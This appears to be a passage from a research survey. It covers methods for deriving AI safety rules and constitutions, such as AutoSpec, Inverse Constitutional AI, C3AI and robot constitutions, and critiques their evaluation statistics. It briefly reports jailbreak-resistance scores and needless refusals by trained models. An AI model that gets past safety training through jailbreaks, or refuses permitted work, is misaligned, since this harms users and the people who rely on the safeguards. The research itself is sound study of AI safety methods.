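The code result is good, with a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.917. The robot result is weaker than it looks, partly because it rests on only 30 traces. Its precision of 0.800 and recall of 0.889 most likely mean that the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe tasks and wrongly flagged four of the 12 safe ones. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for that recall runs from about 65 to 99 percent. The F1 of 0.842 is also below the 0.881 that the language-model classifier scored in the headline table. The test sets differ, so this doesn't prove that the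 classifier is better, but AutoSpec's advantage on robots is unproven.

Ma and colleagues describe the held-out 30 percent of traces as a simulation of future workloads, but real future workloads could differ more from the training traces than a randomly chosen test set does. If a RedCode category has four traces, the chance that all four end up in the test set is 0.3^4, or less than 1 percent, so AutoSpec had almost certainly seen examples of nearly every kind of hazard in the code test. The experiment therefore measures how well the rules carry over to new instances of familiar hazards.

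Inside the loop, AutoSpec uses the same labelled traces to find mistakes and to choose between repairs. Other designs use separate data for these two steps. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads failures from one set of prompts and proposes one rule edit at a time. The system then scores the old and new versions on another set, so an edit that fixes only the failures the model read does not improve the score.

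### Safe traces written to avoid the predicates

The false-alarm figures for code have a further problem. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Codex for harmless operations that resemble the unsafe categories but "avoid triggering security predicates". AutoSpec builds its rules from a library of such predicates, and a rule that requires a predicate to be true cannot flag a trace on which that predicate is false, even if the rule would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. A low number of false alarms on these traces therefore partly reflects how well GPT-5.1-Codex followed its instructions.

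The expert rules still raised 31 false alarms, so the instructions either didn't work completely or covered only some of the predicates. Ma and colleagues present the safe traces' resemblance to unsafe categories as a way of making the test harder, but it would do so only if those traces were free to trigger the predicates. Real work often triggers them. For example, the predicate `submit_post_request` concerns a standard way of sending data to a website, which many harmless scripts need to do.

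The unsafe traces also come from a benchmark, while the safe ones come from a model, so a rule could score well by detecting a pattern in the model's code unrelated to safety. Safe sessions recorded from real users would be a much better test of how often the rules interrupt legitimate work.

### How much evidence a new rule needs

The credentials rule in the network-call example rests on one trace. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a later system that also revises symbolic rules from feedback, requires much more evidence. A language model proposes the edits, and a program rejects any set of rules that contradict each other. A rule that passes this check still has no effect until enough labelled cases support it.

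VEPA starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each rule. After s supporting cases and no contrary ones, the median estimate of the error rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s+1)). The rule becomes active when this median falls to 5 percent or below, which takes 13 cases. One contrary case raises the requirement to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. Because the threshold applies to the median, a rule that barely qualifies has a nearly even chance, under the model's assumptions, of being wrong more than 5 percent of the time. The count can also include the cases that prompted the rule, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than the count suggests.

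Nguyen and colleagues tested the system by having it judge each batch of events before seeing any of that batch's labels. By the last round, F1 was 0.81 and 0.76 on two of its benchmarks, counting only events that an active rule covered. AutoSpec's higher scores don't show that its rules are better, because the benchmarks are different and Nguyen and colleagues' F1 averages the scores for allowing and refusing.

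AutoSpec can produce a working rule from a single credential theft. VEPA would need 13 supporting cases, and until it had them it would leave the decision to a fallback such as a language model. Waiting for that much evidence may be reasonable for common, minor hazards, but it is much harder to defend for rare and serious ones.

### When the right predicate is missing

Like Popper, AutoSpec depends on its vocabulary of predicates. Ma and colleagues reply that the mistakes left when the loop stops show exactly where a new predicate would help, which makes gaps in the library measurable. In the network-call example, someone could examine the three remaining false alarms to find out what makes those scripts safe.

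This is a useful way to find some gaps, but a mistake can also remain because someone mislabelled the trace or because AutoSpec ran out of rounds. It may have run out of rounds on robots, where the run stopped at its five-round limit just after F1 had risen from 0.885 to 0.933. More rounds might have removed some of the seven remaining errors without any new predicates.

Like Popper, AutoSpec gives no warning of hazards absent from the labelled traces. Ma and colleagues suggest adding traces from red-teaming, which would expose missing predicates, but only for the attacks the red team finds.

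## Inverse Constitutional AI: extracting principles from human preferences

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a method by Findeis and colleagues, looks for a short constitution that accounts for people's choices between pairs of answers. It relies on a language model's ability to write a principle about any quality it can describe, such as politeness or vagueness, and to judge which of two answers has more of that quality. Popper and AutoSpec, by contrast, can only combine predicates that someone has already programmed.

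Formally, let p_o be the original choices, and let p_M(c) be the choices that a model M makes on the same pairs when it follows constitution c. The task is to find the c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n,

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two choices match and n is the largest number of principles allowed.

Under this definition, a constitution does well if it matches people's choices, whether or not those choices were good. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons of general-purpose answers, ICAI produced a constitution that favoured verbose or redundant answers. The constitution that did best on new pairs began with "Select the response that includes redundant information." Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators consciously followed such a rule. They stress that a principle can fit the choices without having been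 the reason for them, and that quite different constitutions can fit equally well.

### From comparisons to a constitution

ICAI has five steps: generation, clustering, sampling, testing and filtering. In generation, a model takes one comparison at a time and proposes rules of at most ten words to explain the choice. By default, ICAI prompts the model once for likely reasons and once for rules that pick out faults, telling it in the second prompt that the annotator was looking for bad answers. Findeis and colleagues use both prompts because a single prompt rarely gave them enough variety.

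Many of the resulting candidates are near-duplicates, so the clustering step groups them by meaning. An embedding model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and the k-means algorithm sorts these lists into k clusters. The sampling step then picks one candidate at random from each cluster and discards the rest.

A model tests each remaining candidate principle on every comparison, using it to vote for one of the two answers, or for neither if the principle isn't relevant. A program then counts how often each principle was correct, incorrect or not relevant.

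Filtering removes principles that do not help. To exclude rules too specific to generalise, it also removes, by default, any that were relevant to less than 10 percent of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n. Findeis and colleagues mostly used n = 5. On a small artificial dataset, agreement rose from 52 percent with one principle to 87 percent with five, but only to 90 percent with ten.

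### Counting the votes for one principle

One principle that Findeis and colleagues tested on AlpacaEval was to select the response that "provides a numbered list format". It was relevant to 79 of the 648 pairs (12.2 percent) and correct on 58 of those (73.4 percent). It was wrong on the other 21, so its net score is 58 − 21 = 37. In general, a principle with relevance r and accuracy a has a net score of N × r × (2a − 1) on N pairs.

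The same arithmetic gives the counts for other principles they tested. The last column shows how the default filter would treat them.

| Select the response that... | Relevant pairs | Correct | Incorrect | Net score | Default filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list format | 79 (12.2%) | 58 | 21 | 37 | passes |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 521 (80.4%) | 272 | 249 | 23 | passes |
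| uses more formal language | 44 (6.8%) | 25 | 19 | 6 | too rarely relevant |
| assigns sole blame without context | 5 (0.8%) | 4 | 1 | 3 | too rarely relevant |
| is overly general and vague | 102 (15.7%) | 31 | 71 | −40 | more often wrong than right |

The rule about lengthy answers is barely better than a coin toss when it applies, but it passes because it applies so often. A principle that applied to 32 pairs and was correct on all of them would have a higher net score, 32, but the 10 percent threshold would still remove it. Principles about rare hazards are likely to be like this.

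The last row shows that people clearly disliked vague answers, so a principle against vagueness would probably have scored about 40, more than anything else in the table. But ICAI, unlike AutoSpec, never edits a rule, so that principle can enter the constitution only if the generator also proposed it.

### Good candidates that no one tests

Random sampling from clusters can discard a good principle before any test. Findeis and colleagues warn in a footnote that with too few clusters, "good principles may never be tested". In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran ICAI with 400 candidates and 100 clusters, which left 300 candidates untested on each dataset. If only one of the four candidates in a cluster is well worded, it has a 75 percent chance of being discarded. Popper also skips most hypotheses, but only those that an earlier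 failure has ruled out.

Using more clusters reduces the loss, but it requires more testing and lets more duplicates through. Duplicates matter because ICAI scores principles one at a time, although the formal problem concerns the whole constitution. Five versions of the same good principle would all score well, but the other four would add little to the first. An optional final step reduces this problem by clustering the top-ranked principles again and keeping the best one from each cluster.

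The testing and filtering steps are still worth having. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random choice among the clustered principles, agreement fell on all four datasets they tried, from 87 to 52 percent on one and from 66 to 41 percent on another.

### How well the constitutions reproduce people's choices

Findeis and colleagues compared a model that followed a generated constitution with a "default annotator", the same model asked only which answer was better. They began with three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs, each built from three known rules. One dataset used neutral rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. Another used rules that models already follow, such as preferring truthful answers, and the third reversed those rules. For these datasets, they tested each constitution on the same pairs used to generate it.

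Inverse Constitutional AI also tests AlpacaEval with every human choice flipped, using 65 pairs for generation and 65 for testing. Models already share most of the original preferences, so a constitution has little to add, but on the flipped data it has to override the model's default preferences. The figures below are percentages of agreement, averaged over six runs (four for the Claude models).

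| Dataset | Test pairs | Model applying the constitution | Default annotator | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neutral | 30 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38 | 87 |
| Synthetic, familiar | 30 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 92 |
| Synthetic, reversed | 30 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0 | 84 |
| AlpacaEval, original | 65 | GPT-4o | 73 | 68 |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 | GPT-4o | 27 | 66 |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36 | 39 |
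| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 | Claude 3 Opus | 24 | 59 |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 | Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 60 |
| AlpacaEval, flipped, larger | 324 | GPT-4o | 34 | 61 |

The constitution raises agreement on the flipped data from 27 to 66 percent, but simply reversing the default annotator's answers gives 72 percent. The single instruction "choose the worse answer" might therefore have worked better than the constitution. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may put the model into an "opposite persona" that reverses its judgement even where none of the principles applies. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can follow principles it would normally reject, but it is weaker evidence that ICAI can find subtle rules in real preferences.

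GPT-4o wrote all the constitutions for AlpacaEval, so the other models' results show how well its principles transfer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices hardly changed, while those of the Claude models changed a great deal, though Findeis and colleagues tested the Claude models on only one constitution, the one that had done best on its training pairs. With 65 test pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so agreement of 59 or 60 percent is not clearly better than chance. Current models are much stronger than all of these and may follow unfamiliar principles more reliably.

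The experiment most relevant to safety used 100 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. Every constitution that ICAI generated from them included a principle against promoting illegal actions. On 1,000 new comparisons, the constitutions beat the default annotator.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, obtained a less encouraging result on data from the same collection. They used 1,000 comparisons to generate a constitution and 500 to test it, and ICAI's principles reproduced 60.7 percent of the choices. As a control, they had the model follow an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, and it still agreed with 56.6 percent of the choices. Without a control like this, researchers can easily credit a constitution with judgements the model would have made anyway.

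### Looking for more general principles

Henneking and Beger trace ICAI's weaknesses to its candidate principles. Later steps never rewrite a principle, so the constitution can't be better than what the model proposes after seeing a single comparison. In their trials, many of the proposed principles were tied to one example, such as a principle for selecting the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

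The first variant prompts the generator for more general principles and selects the candidate closest to the centre of each cluster instead of sampling one at random. The second variant also uses three embedding models, for content, style and sentiment, to find comparisons in which the two answers differ in similar ways. It then gives the generator three such comparisons at once and prompts it for principles that explain them all.

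| Test data | Test pairs | ICAI | General prompt and central candidate | Also grouped comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from five known principles | 50 | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Pairs with clearly different quality ratings | 500 | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Real harmlessness choices | 500 | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% |

The variants helped where one answer was clearly better but made no difference on the real harmlessness choices. Findeis and colleagues tried a similar idea, showing the generator five randomly grouped comparisons. Agreement rose from 66 to 72 percent on flipped AlpacaEval but fell from 84 to 69 percent on the reversed synthetic data.

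Clifford and colleagues also found that ICAI's candidate principles were often either so narrow that they almost never applied or so vague that the judging model had to decide what they meant. Their version, ICAI+, rewrites weak candidates using examples of where they fail. Different ways of applying the same list still often lead to different choices. *Democratic ICAI* (2026) instead has personas debate each comparison and draws principles from their competing explanations. It reports that this predicts people's preferences on creative tasks better on average.

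### Starting from people's stated reasons

All these methods ask a model to guess why someone preferred an answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the guess can be wrong. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase in English, and the other says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for clarification. The annotator preferred the second. A model might conclude that people want more detail, but the annotator had written that the request for English seemed dismissive.

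Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses such written reasons along with PRISM, a survey in which people described the principles they thought AI should follow. The survey matters for safety because models that already behave well seldom produce answers that would prompt a complaint about harm. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5 percent of the annotators' reasons and 10.7 percent of the survey answers. For fairness, the figures were 0.7 and 11.5 percent.

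A model rewrites each reason as a general principle and splits each survey answer into separate principles. The system then clusters the principles from each source. For the reasons, it merges principles that are similar enough, without fixing the number of clusters in advance, so an unusual principle can keep its own cluster. For the survey, it uses a clustering method designed to give each group of like-minded people a fair share of the clusters. A model then summarises the five principles nearest each cluster's centre, so the candidate principle no longer depends on a random draw.

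The two sources have different checkers. For principles drawn from reasons, a model votes on the original comparisons, as in ICAI, but the score is

correct votes / (relevant comparisons + 9).

The 9 added to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply, but less severely than ICAI's filter does. A principle that is right on all 30 comparisons it applies to scores 30/39, or 0.77. One that is right on 300 out of 500 scores 300/509, or 0.59. ICAI's net score would reverse that order, giving the first principle 30 and the second 100.

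The survey principles have no matching comparisons, so the system ranks their clusters by how similar the statements in each one are, which Bell and colleagues treat as a rough sign of consensus. This measure is an average, so a cluster does not rank higher for representing more people, and a small group with nearly identical wording can outrank a large group that words its concern in many ways. The final constitution takes five principles from each source. Bell and colleagues call it a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify, and they warn that its scores do not amount to public support.

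### How people compared the two constitutions

Bell and colleagues generated two ten-principle constitutions, one with their method and one with ICAI, and recruited 101 people to judge them. Fifty-one of the participants saw both constitutions in full.

| Question | Grounded constitution | ICAI constitution | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred for personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Preferred for governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
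| Rated higher for moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Rated higher for coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Rated more acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

When participants explained their preferences, they mentioned factual accuracy most often. Bell and colleagues say that all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. But the counts for those themes in their table add up to only 48, so the table and the figure of 70 cannot both be right.

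The other 50 people rated individual principles without seeing the full lists. They gave ICAI's principles slightly higher average ratings than the grounded constitution's on all nine questions, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. Bell and colleagues conclude that the quality of a constitution depends on more than the quality of its individual principles. This may be because all ten ICAI principles concern clear, detailed and helpful answers. Each is hard to object to, and only someone who sees the whole list can notice that it doesn't mention harm, honesty or bias. The grounded constitution includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and a principle on acting impartially.

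The comparison doesn't show how much the written reasons helped, because the grounded constitution also drew on the survey, while the ICAI constitution did not. The principles on harm and impartiality probably came from the survey, and Bell and colleagues connect participants' preferences to the difference in data. A fairer test would compare ICAI with a constitution built from the reasons alone.

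Bell and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The researchers coded the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of those from the model trained on the grounded constitution, compared with 37 percent for the ICAI version. The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. The comparison covers only one constitution of each kind, but the gap is large and is consistent with the ICAI list having no principle about harm.

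### Selecting from principles that already exist

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, select from existing principles instead of generating new ones. They collected 495 statements from AI constitutions, public input and psychology, narrowed these to 185, and had a model rewrite each as an instruction for choosing between two answers. Another model, Llama-3-8B, then applied every principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen an answer. On average, a principle matched people's choices 57.8 percent of the time, and the best one matched only 62.5 percent.

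Their other selection method comes from psychometrics, where researchers use it to shorten questionnaires. It builds a graph in which each principle is a node, and two principles are strongly linked if applying them tends to select the same answers. The method removes near-duplicates and keeps well-connected principles that fall into the same group each time the analysis is repeated on resampled data. It uses only the correlations between principles, so it needs no human choices. It may discard a principle that is unlike all the others, even if no other principle covers the same hazard.

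This method kept 15 of 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one model on the full list and another on the short one. The short-list model was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It scored 0.68, against 0.58 for the full-list model and 0.45 for a baseline model trained on neither list. It also refused needlessly less often and did about as well against misuse (0.69 against 0.70), so most of the principles were unnecessary on these tests. They did not train a model on 15 principles chosen at random, so it is unclear how much using the graph to choose the principles contributed to these results.

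Kyrychenko and colleagues also compared positively worded principles, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", with negatively worded ones, such as "choose the response that is least aggressive". The positive principles matched people's choices more often, with an odds ratio of 1.27. They describe this as 27 percent more likely, but an odds ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities. For example, if negative principles matched 55 percent of choices, positive ones would match about 61 percent.

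After training, the pattern reversed. For each principle, a judge model chose between the answers of the trained model and the baseline. Eight of the ten principles on which the model trained on the full list did best had negative wording, and eight of the ten on which it did worst had positive wording. Across all 58 principles, the judge preferred its answers only 45.5 percent of the time, so by this measure training made it slightly worse at following its constitution. The wording may not have caused the reversal, because the negative principles were mostly about specific matters such as medical advice and cultural sensitivity, while many of the positive ones were about broad ideals such as benefiting humanity. Separating the effects of wording and content would require testing the same principle in both forms.

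Agreement with human choices can be a misleading test of a principle. The principle on caution about medical advice agreed with only 51.3 percent of people's choices, one of the three lowest scores of the 185, yet it was among the principles that the trained model followed best. Unlike ICAI, Kyrychenko and colleagues' test made the judge pick an answer even when a principle was irrelevant. If a principle is relevant to a share r of conversations, correct on a share a of those, and no better than a coin toss on the rest, its agreement is 0.5 + r × (a − 0.5). A principle relevant to 3 percent of conversations and correct on 90 percent of them would therefore score 51.2 percent, close to the 50 percent expected of a useless principle. Letting the judge abstain, as ICAI does, can distinguish the two, but only if accuracy is also measured separately, because ICAI's net score would rank them just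 as close together.

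## What a list of principles leaves undecided

The methods in the previous section score principles one at a time. But several principles can apply to the same case and support different answers, and few constitutions include a rule for settling such conflicts. To measure how much this matters, Clifford and colleagues took lists that had already been generated and filtered, kept the wording fixed, and compared different procedures for applying them.

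### Three roles and four measures

Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The discoverer is the model that writes the principles. The annotator is the model that votes on each comparison for each principle separately, as in ICAI's testing step. The executor makes the final decision. It can be either a formula that combines the annotator's votes or a model judge that reads the whole list of principles and both answers, then picks an answer without seeing the votes.

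A principle's coverage, or relevance, is the share of comparisons to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of its votes that match people's choices. The reconstruction accuracy of a whole constitution is the share of comparisons on which the executor's decision matches the human choice. Agreement between executors is the share on which two executors reach the same decision, right or wrong, from the same constitution.

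### Two ways to combine three principles

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Three principles apply: be accurate, refer to experts, and reduce the user's anxiety. Suppose answer A accurately lists the possible causes, including frightening ones, while answer B is vaguer but reassures the user and recommends seeing a doctor.

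| Place on the list | Principle | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be accurate | A |
| 2 | Refer to experts | B |
| 3 | Reduce anxiety | B |

Suppose a list ranks accuracy above two other principles, and accuracy favours answer A while the other two favour answer B. A majority vote picks B. A priority vote goes down the list and stops at the first principle that favours either answer, so it picks A. Moving accuracy to the bottom of the list would switch the priority vote to B and leave the majority vote unchanged.

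If the three principles have weights that add up to 1, answer A wins when the weight on accuracy, w, is greater than one half, because it then exceeds the other two weights combined. Majority vote gives each principle a third, while priority vote in effect gives the first one more than half. The wording of the principles doesn't determine w. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats a winner as justified only if every permitted weighting produces it, and by that test these three principles justify neither answer.

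When principles conflict or none is relevant, whoever chooses between the answers is free to decide which is better. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "alignment discretion". According to the summary of their findings in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), these cases together make up a large portion of the data used for alignment training.

### Results on the test comparisons

Clifford and colleagues used human choices from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They ran the procedure on each dataset with six model stacks, each built around one model from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek, for 18 runs. Each constitution had 30 principles, selected to make majority vote as accurate as possible on the training comparisons. The test sets had 128 comparisons for AlpacaEval and 400 each for PRISM and Chatbot Arena.

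Two of the executors learn from the training data how to combine the votes. One is a single decision tree, and the other, LightGBM, combines many small trees. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the test comparisons, which was lower than in training. The ICAI+ columns give results for the revised method described below.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
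|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Single decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With ICAI's principles, the judge was only 3.8 points more accurate than majority vote, but the two disagreed on 26.6 percent of comparisons, and in those cases the choice of executor decided the answer. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so exactly one executor was right whenever they disagreed. The judge alone was right on 15.2 percent of all comparisons and majority vote alone on 11.4 percent, which means the judge was right in just 57 percent of the disagreements.

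Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge's small advantage comes partly from its own preferences, which it can use to fill gaps in the list and settle conflicts. Henneking and Beger's control with an irrelevant constitution also supports this explanation.

The single decision tree did worst, possibly because a tree needs many end points to reproduce a majority vote, as Clifford and colleagues prove. A tree checks one vote after another until it reaches an end point with a decision. To reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles, every path that ends in "choose A" must first confirm that more than half the votes are for A. This takes at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, or 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority vote over 30 principles needs only 61. A tree small enough for people to read will therefore tend to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest.

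### Disagreement about a single principle

Executors that combine votes also depend on the annotator. To test how much, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models annotate them. Pairs of models agreed 82.8 percent of the time on whether a principle was relevant. When both marked it relevant, they voted for the same answer 72.2 percent of the time. A single model run repeatedly agreed with itself on 87.0 percent of relevance decisions and 80.5 percent of votes, even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

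Clifford and colleagues fairly conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how models interpret a principle, but inconsistency within a single model seems to matter more. Pairs of different models disagreed on 27.8 percent of votes on average, while a single model disagreed with itself on 19.5 percent. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement between models. Pairs that included it agreed on about 66 percent of votes, while DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on about 79 percent.

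Stronger models still disagree when the document is longer and the cases are harder. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 responses against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. Pairs of these models agreed 68 to 77 percent of the time. In one case, the response gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they wanted, without evolution or climate change. The o3 model found no violation because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. The researchers had generated their scenarios to force trade-offs between values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

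Models also disagree about how to apply short rules to everyday requests. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five open models apply each one to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

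The contents of a constitution also depend on which model discovers the principles. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same test accuracy, 65.7 and 66.0 percent, but very different contents. DeepSeek's included principles about personal relationships and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included principles about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical cash-flow advice.

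### ICAI+: filter early and rewrite

ICAI+ tries to improve the principles before they reach the executor. It tests each candidate on up to 100 comparisons and can discard early those that are rarely relevant or often wrong. A candidate must be relevant to at least 2 or 4 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. In all but one configuration, ICAI+ discards candidates with accuracy below 55 percent and accepts those that reach 65 percent. In between, a model rewrites the principle using comparisons where it worked and others where it failed.

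The rewriting prompt encourages exceptions. One resulting principle favours concrete details about features unless the user has requested brevity or a simplified format. An exception like this settles a possible conflict within the principle itself, so the executor has less to decide.

The new principles also applied to more of the test comparisons, on average about 50 percent instead of 17, so a list of 30 produced about 15 votes per comparison instead of five. Average accuracy per principle rose only from about 60 to 62 percent. The extra votes probably explain part of majority vote's improvement, because the first answer wins whenever the votes are tied or there are none.

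With the rewritten principles of ICAI+, agreement between the judge and majority vote rose from 73.4 to 78.4 percent, though each figure has a margin of error of about four points. Majority vote gained almost four points of accuracy and the judge gained one. The judge's gain came entirely from AlpacaEval, where its accuracy rose by about three points on average, and its accuracy on the other two datasets hardly changed. Majority vote beat the judge in none of the 18 runs with the original principles, but in seven with ICAI+. Agreement between annotators rose only from 72.2 to 73.0 percent of votes.

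### How a coin-flip principle gets accepted

The accuracy thresholds are unreliable for principles that seldom apply. A principle that is relevant to only 5 of the 100 comparisons, and has a 50 percent chance of being right on each of them, still has enough coverage to pass. If the five votes are independent, the chance of exactly k correct votes is C(5, k)/32, where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the five.

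| Correct votes | Accuracy | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 40% or less | 16/32 = 50% | discarded |
| 3 | 60% | 10/32 = 31% | sent for rewriting |
| 4 or 5 | 80% or more | 6/32 = 19% | accepted |

The settings also allow ICAI+ to check accuracy after the fourth vote. This would raise the share of coin-flip principles it discards to 69 percent, but it would still accept 19 percent. A principle that ends with four or five correct votes must have at least three after the first four, so it always passes the earlier check.

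A principle that is right half the time and applies to 50 comparisons would need 33 correct votes to be accepted, which happens less than 2 percent of the time. Requiring more votes would keep out most useless principles, but testing principles about rare hazards would then take many more comparisons. With only five votes, a good principle that is right 80 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance of being accepted and a 6 percent chance of being discarded.

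### Better wording or an explicit rule

Clifford and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate a constitution and its executor as one system. In their ICAI+ results, better principles brought majority vote within a point of the judge's accuracy, which could suggest that the real problem is poor wording. Even with similar accuracy, though, the two executors disagreed on 21.6 percent of comparisons, and the judge was right in only about 52 percent of those.

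*From Structure to Validity* (2026), by Qian, Chen and colleagues, kept expert-written criteria fixed and compared four ways of combining the scores. With each of two judges, accuracy varied by less than two points across the methods. This suggests that a more elaborate formula is unlikely to improve accuracy much, but it doesn't show how often the formulas picked different winners.

Clearer wording can also make judges agree more without improving their decisions. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of scoring guidelines on which five judges disagreed most. On one of three datasets, this raised agreement between the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change on any of the three. ICAI+ has an advantage because it uses human choices to guide its rewriting, which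 Han and Kim's method deliberately avoids.

Rewriting a rule can also change what it requires. He et al. reworded five rules so that a model would apply them consistently under 12 approaches to interpretation. They changed "discourage and oppose" torture to "not promote or condone" it, and disagreement over how to apply the rule almost disappeared. The new version is easier to apply, since a recipe plainly doesn't promote torture, but it no longer requires an answer to oppose torture when the subject comes up. Most of the people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

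Another remedy is to state how to resolve conflicts. Pan and colleagues gave judges exact scores on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one answer was better on some criterion and worse on none. The instructions also prohibited majority voting. Six open models with reasoning switched off still named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the two answers swapped places, and all of those choices matched the result of a majority vote. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements.

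Capable models can follow an explicit rule, but they improvise when they don't have one. When the instructions left the trade-off open, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol picked one side in 176 of 400 tests involving conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice.

An explicit rule doesn't resolve disagreement about how answers score on each criterion. Pan and colleagues also used pairs of answers for which four human raters all saw the same conflict between criteria. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 tests under the explicit rule. It applied the rule correctly each time, but it had scored the criteria differently from the raters.

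Someone also has to choose the rule, and matching people's choices may be a poor guide where safety is concerned. Pan and colleagues compared several rules on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria, one of which was trust, ethics and safety, and also picked an overall winner. The first rule let any three criteria outvote the fourth. The second could give safety more weight, so it named no winner when safety favoured one system and the other three criteria favoured the other. The two rules differed on 238 comparisons. By subtraction from the published totals, people picked an overall winner in 225 of these, and they chose the system favoured on safety in only 14. A rule chosen to match these preferences would let the other three criteria overrule safety.

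## Robot constitutions generated from imagined accidents

A pipeline that learns from recorded sessions or from people's choices needs examples of the hazards its rules should prevent. Robots run by language models are too new to have produced many, and waiting for more accidents would put people at risk. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model imagine the accidents. Their work, led by Google DeepMind, concerns hazards that depend on what the things in a scene are, such as a hot drink handed to a small child. Older research on robot safety dealt mostly with collisions.

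The same process produced both the robot constitutions and the benchmark that tests them. The constitutions are sets of rules that go into the prompt of the model controlling a robot. The benchmark, ASIMOV, contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

### From a photograph to a rule

The pipeline starts from a photograph of a real scene. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, and an image generator draws it. For example, the model might propose adding a toddler reaching for the handle of a hot pan to a photograph of a kitchen counter. The vision-language model then writes, in a single pass, a context, some instructions a robot might receive there, and rules about how to respond. Another part of the benchmark starts from hospital reports of real injuries.

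Imagined accidents can cover hazards missing from the recorded examples that Popper and AutoSpec rely on, but only if the model generates them. The photograph keeps the setting realistic but does not widen the range of hazards.

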